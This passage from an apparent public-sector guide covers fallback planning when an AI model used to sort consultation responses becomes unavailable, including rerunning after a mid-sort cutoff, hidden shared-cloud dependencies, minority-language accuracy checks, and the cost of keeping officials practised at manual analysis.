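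The drill also lets that person set a deadline. If changing models and checking the new results takes three days, and the schedule has seven to spare, the team can wait four days for the service to return. It should start the fallback on the first day anyway, since the computing is cheap, and use the four days only to decide which results to keep. Without a deadline, people tend to keep waiting, because nobody knows when a suspension will end.

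A department should repeat the drill before each large consultation, and whenever either model changes version.

### A cutoff halfway through sorting

The plan changes if the first model has already sorted 5,000 of the 10,000 responses, because letting the fallback sort the rest could distort the results. Suppose that, given the same responses, the first model finds the complaint about evening services in 4 per cent and the fallback finds it in 6 per cent. The combined count would be 200 + 300 = 500, whereas the first model alone would have counted 400 and the fallback alone 600. If most early responses came from cities and most later ones from rural districts, the report would also show rural people as up to 50 per cent more likely to raise the problem, even though the whole difference came from the change of model.

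The fallback should therefore sort all 10,000 responses. The first model's work is still useful because the team can compare the two models on the 5,000 responses both have sorted, a far larger comparison than most ministries would arrange. Officials' corrections to individual responses also remain valid, since they concern what a person wrote.

How much the team has to repeat depends on when the cutoff comes.

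| Stage at the cutoff | What the fallback has to do |
|---|---|
| The model is still listing themes | List them again from the start, because half a list reflects only half the responses |
| Officials have approved the themes and the model is assigning them | Assign the approved themes to every response |
| Sorting is finished and officials are drafting | Nothing, unless a minister asks a new question about the responses |

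A cutoff halfway through also leaves less time to wait before switching models. The team has to repeat its accuracy checks, because the earlier ones covered only the first model. If the checks take four days, the switch takes seven days instead of three. That uses up all the spare time, so the official in charge has to order the switch on the first day of the cutoff.

If there is no time to rerun everything, the team can have the fallback model sort a random 500 of the responses that the first model sorted, measure how much the results differ, and publish separate counts for each model's share of the responses. This is a poor substitute for a full rerun, but readers can at least see where the model changed.

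### How a fallback plan fails

The most likely hidden fault is that both suppliers depend on one cloud. The ministry has an American and a French provider, but both models may run in the same company's data centres. A drill reveals this when the team blocks that company's cloud services and both models stop. Sign-in can create a less obvious dependence. If staff sign in to the ministry's own server through a Microsoft account, losing access to Microsoft's services can leave the open-weight model running but unreachable.

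Another plan fails because nobody tested the fallback in a minority language. Commercial models may do badly in such languages, as Lu and colleagues warn, and smaller open-weight models may do worse. When few responses are in the minority language, these errors barely affect the overall score. Suppose 4 per cent of responses are in that language, and the fallback agrees with human readers on only 50 per cent of them but on 80 per cent of the rest. Its overall agreement is still 78.8 per cent. The team can detect the fault by scoring each language separately, or by noticing that the fallback has left an unusual number of minority-language responses without any theme.

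The last resort is for officials to sort the responses themselves, and over time they may lose the ability. There is some evidence of this from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that after Polish doctors began using AI in some colonoscopies, the share of their examinations without AI that detected precancerous growths fell from about 28 to 22 per cent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall, and sorting opinions is a different skill. In a ministry, the signs would be officials taking longer over each response than a year earlier and disagreeing more often when they read the same answers.

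### The cost of keeping analysts in practice

Keeping the skill is cheap if officials practise on work that the ministry needs anyway. The UK government estimates that 75,000 days of analysis cost £20 million, or about £267 a day. If two officials each read a random sample of 400 responses, at two minutes a response, they use about three and a half days in total, which costs about £950. Doing this for 20 large consultations a year would cost about £19,000. The same reading also checks the model's summary, so the only extra work is to rotate the task among staff and record their speed and agreement.

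Practised staff still couldn't replace the model in every consultation. At two minutes each, the 10,000 bus responses would take one person about 44 working days. A team of six could finish in seven to eight days at a cost of roughly £12,000, which is just about manageable in an emergency. Canada's 64,600 answers would take the same team nearly ten weeks. For a consultation of that size, the manual plan should be to read a random sample of answers to each question and publish estimates with margins of error and a note that rare views may be missing.
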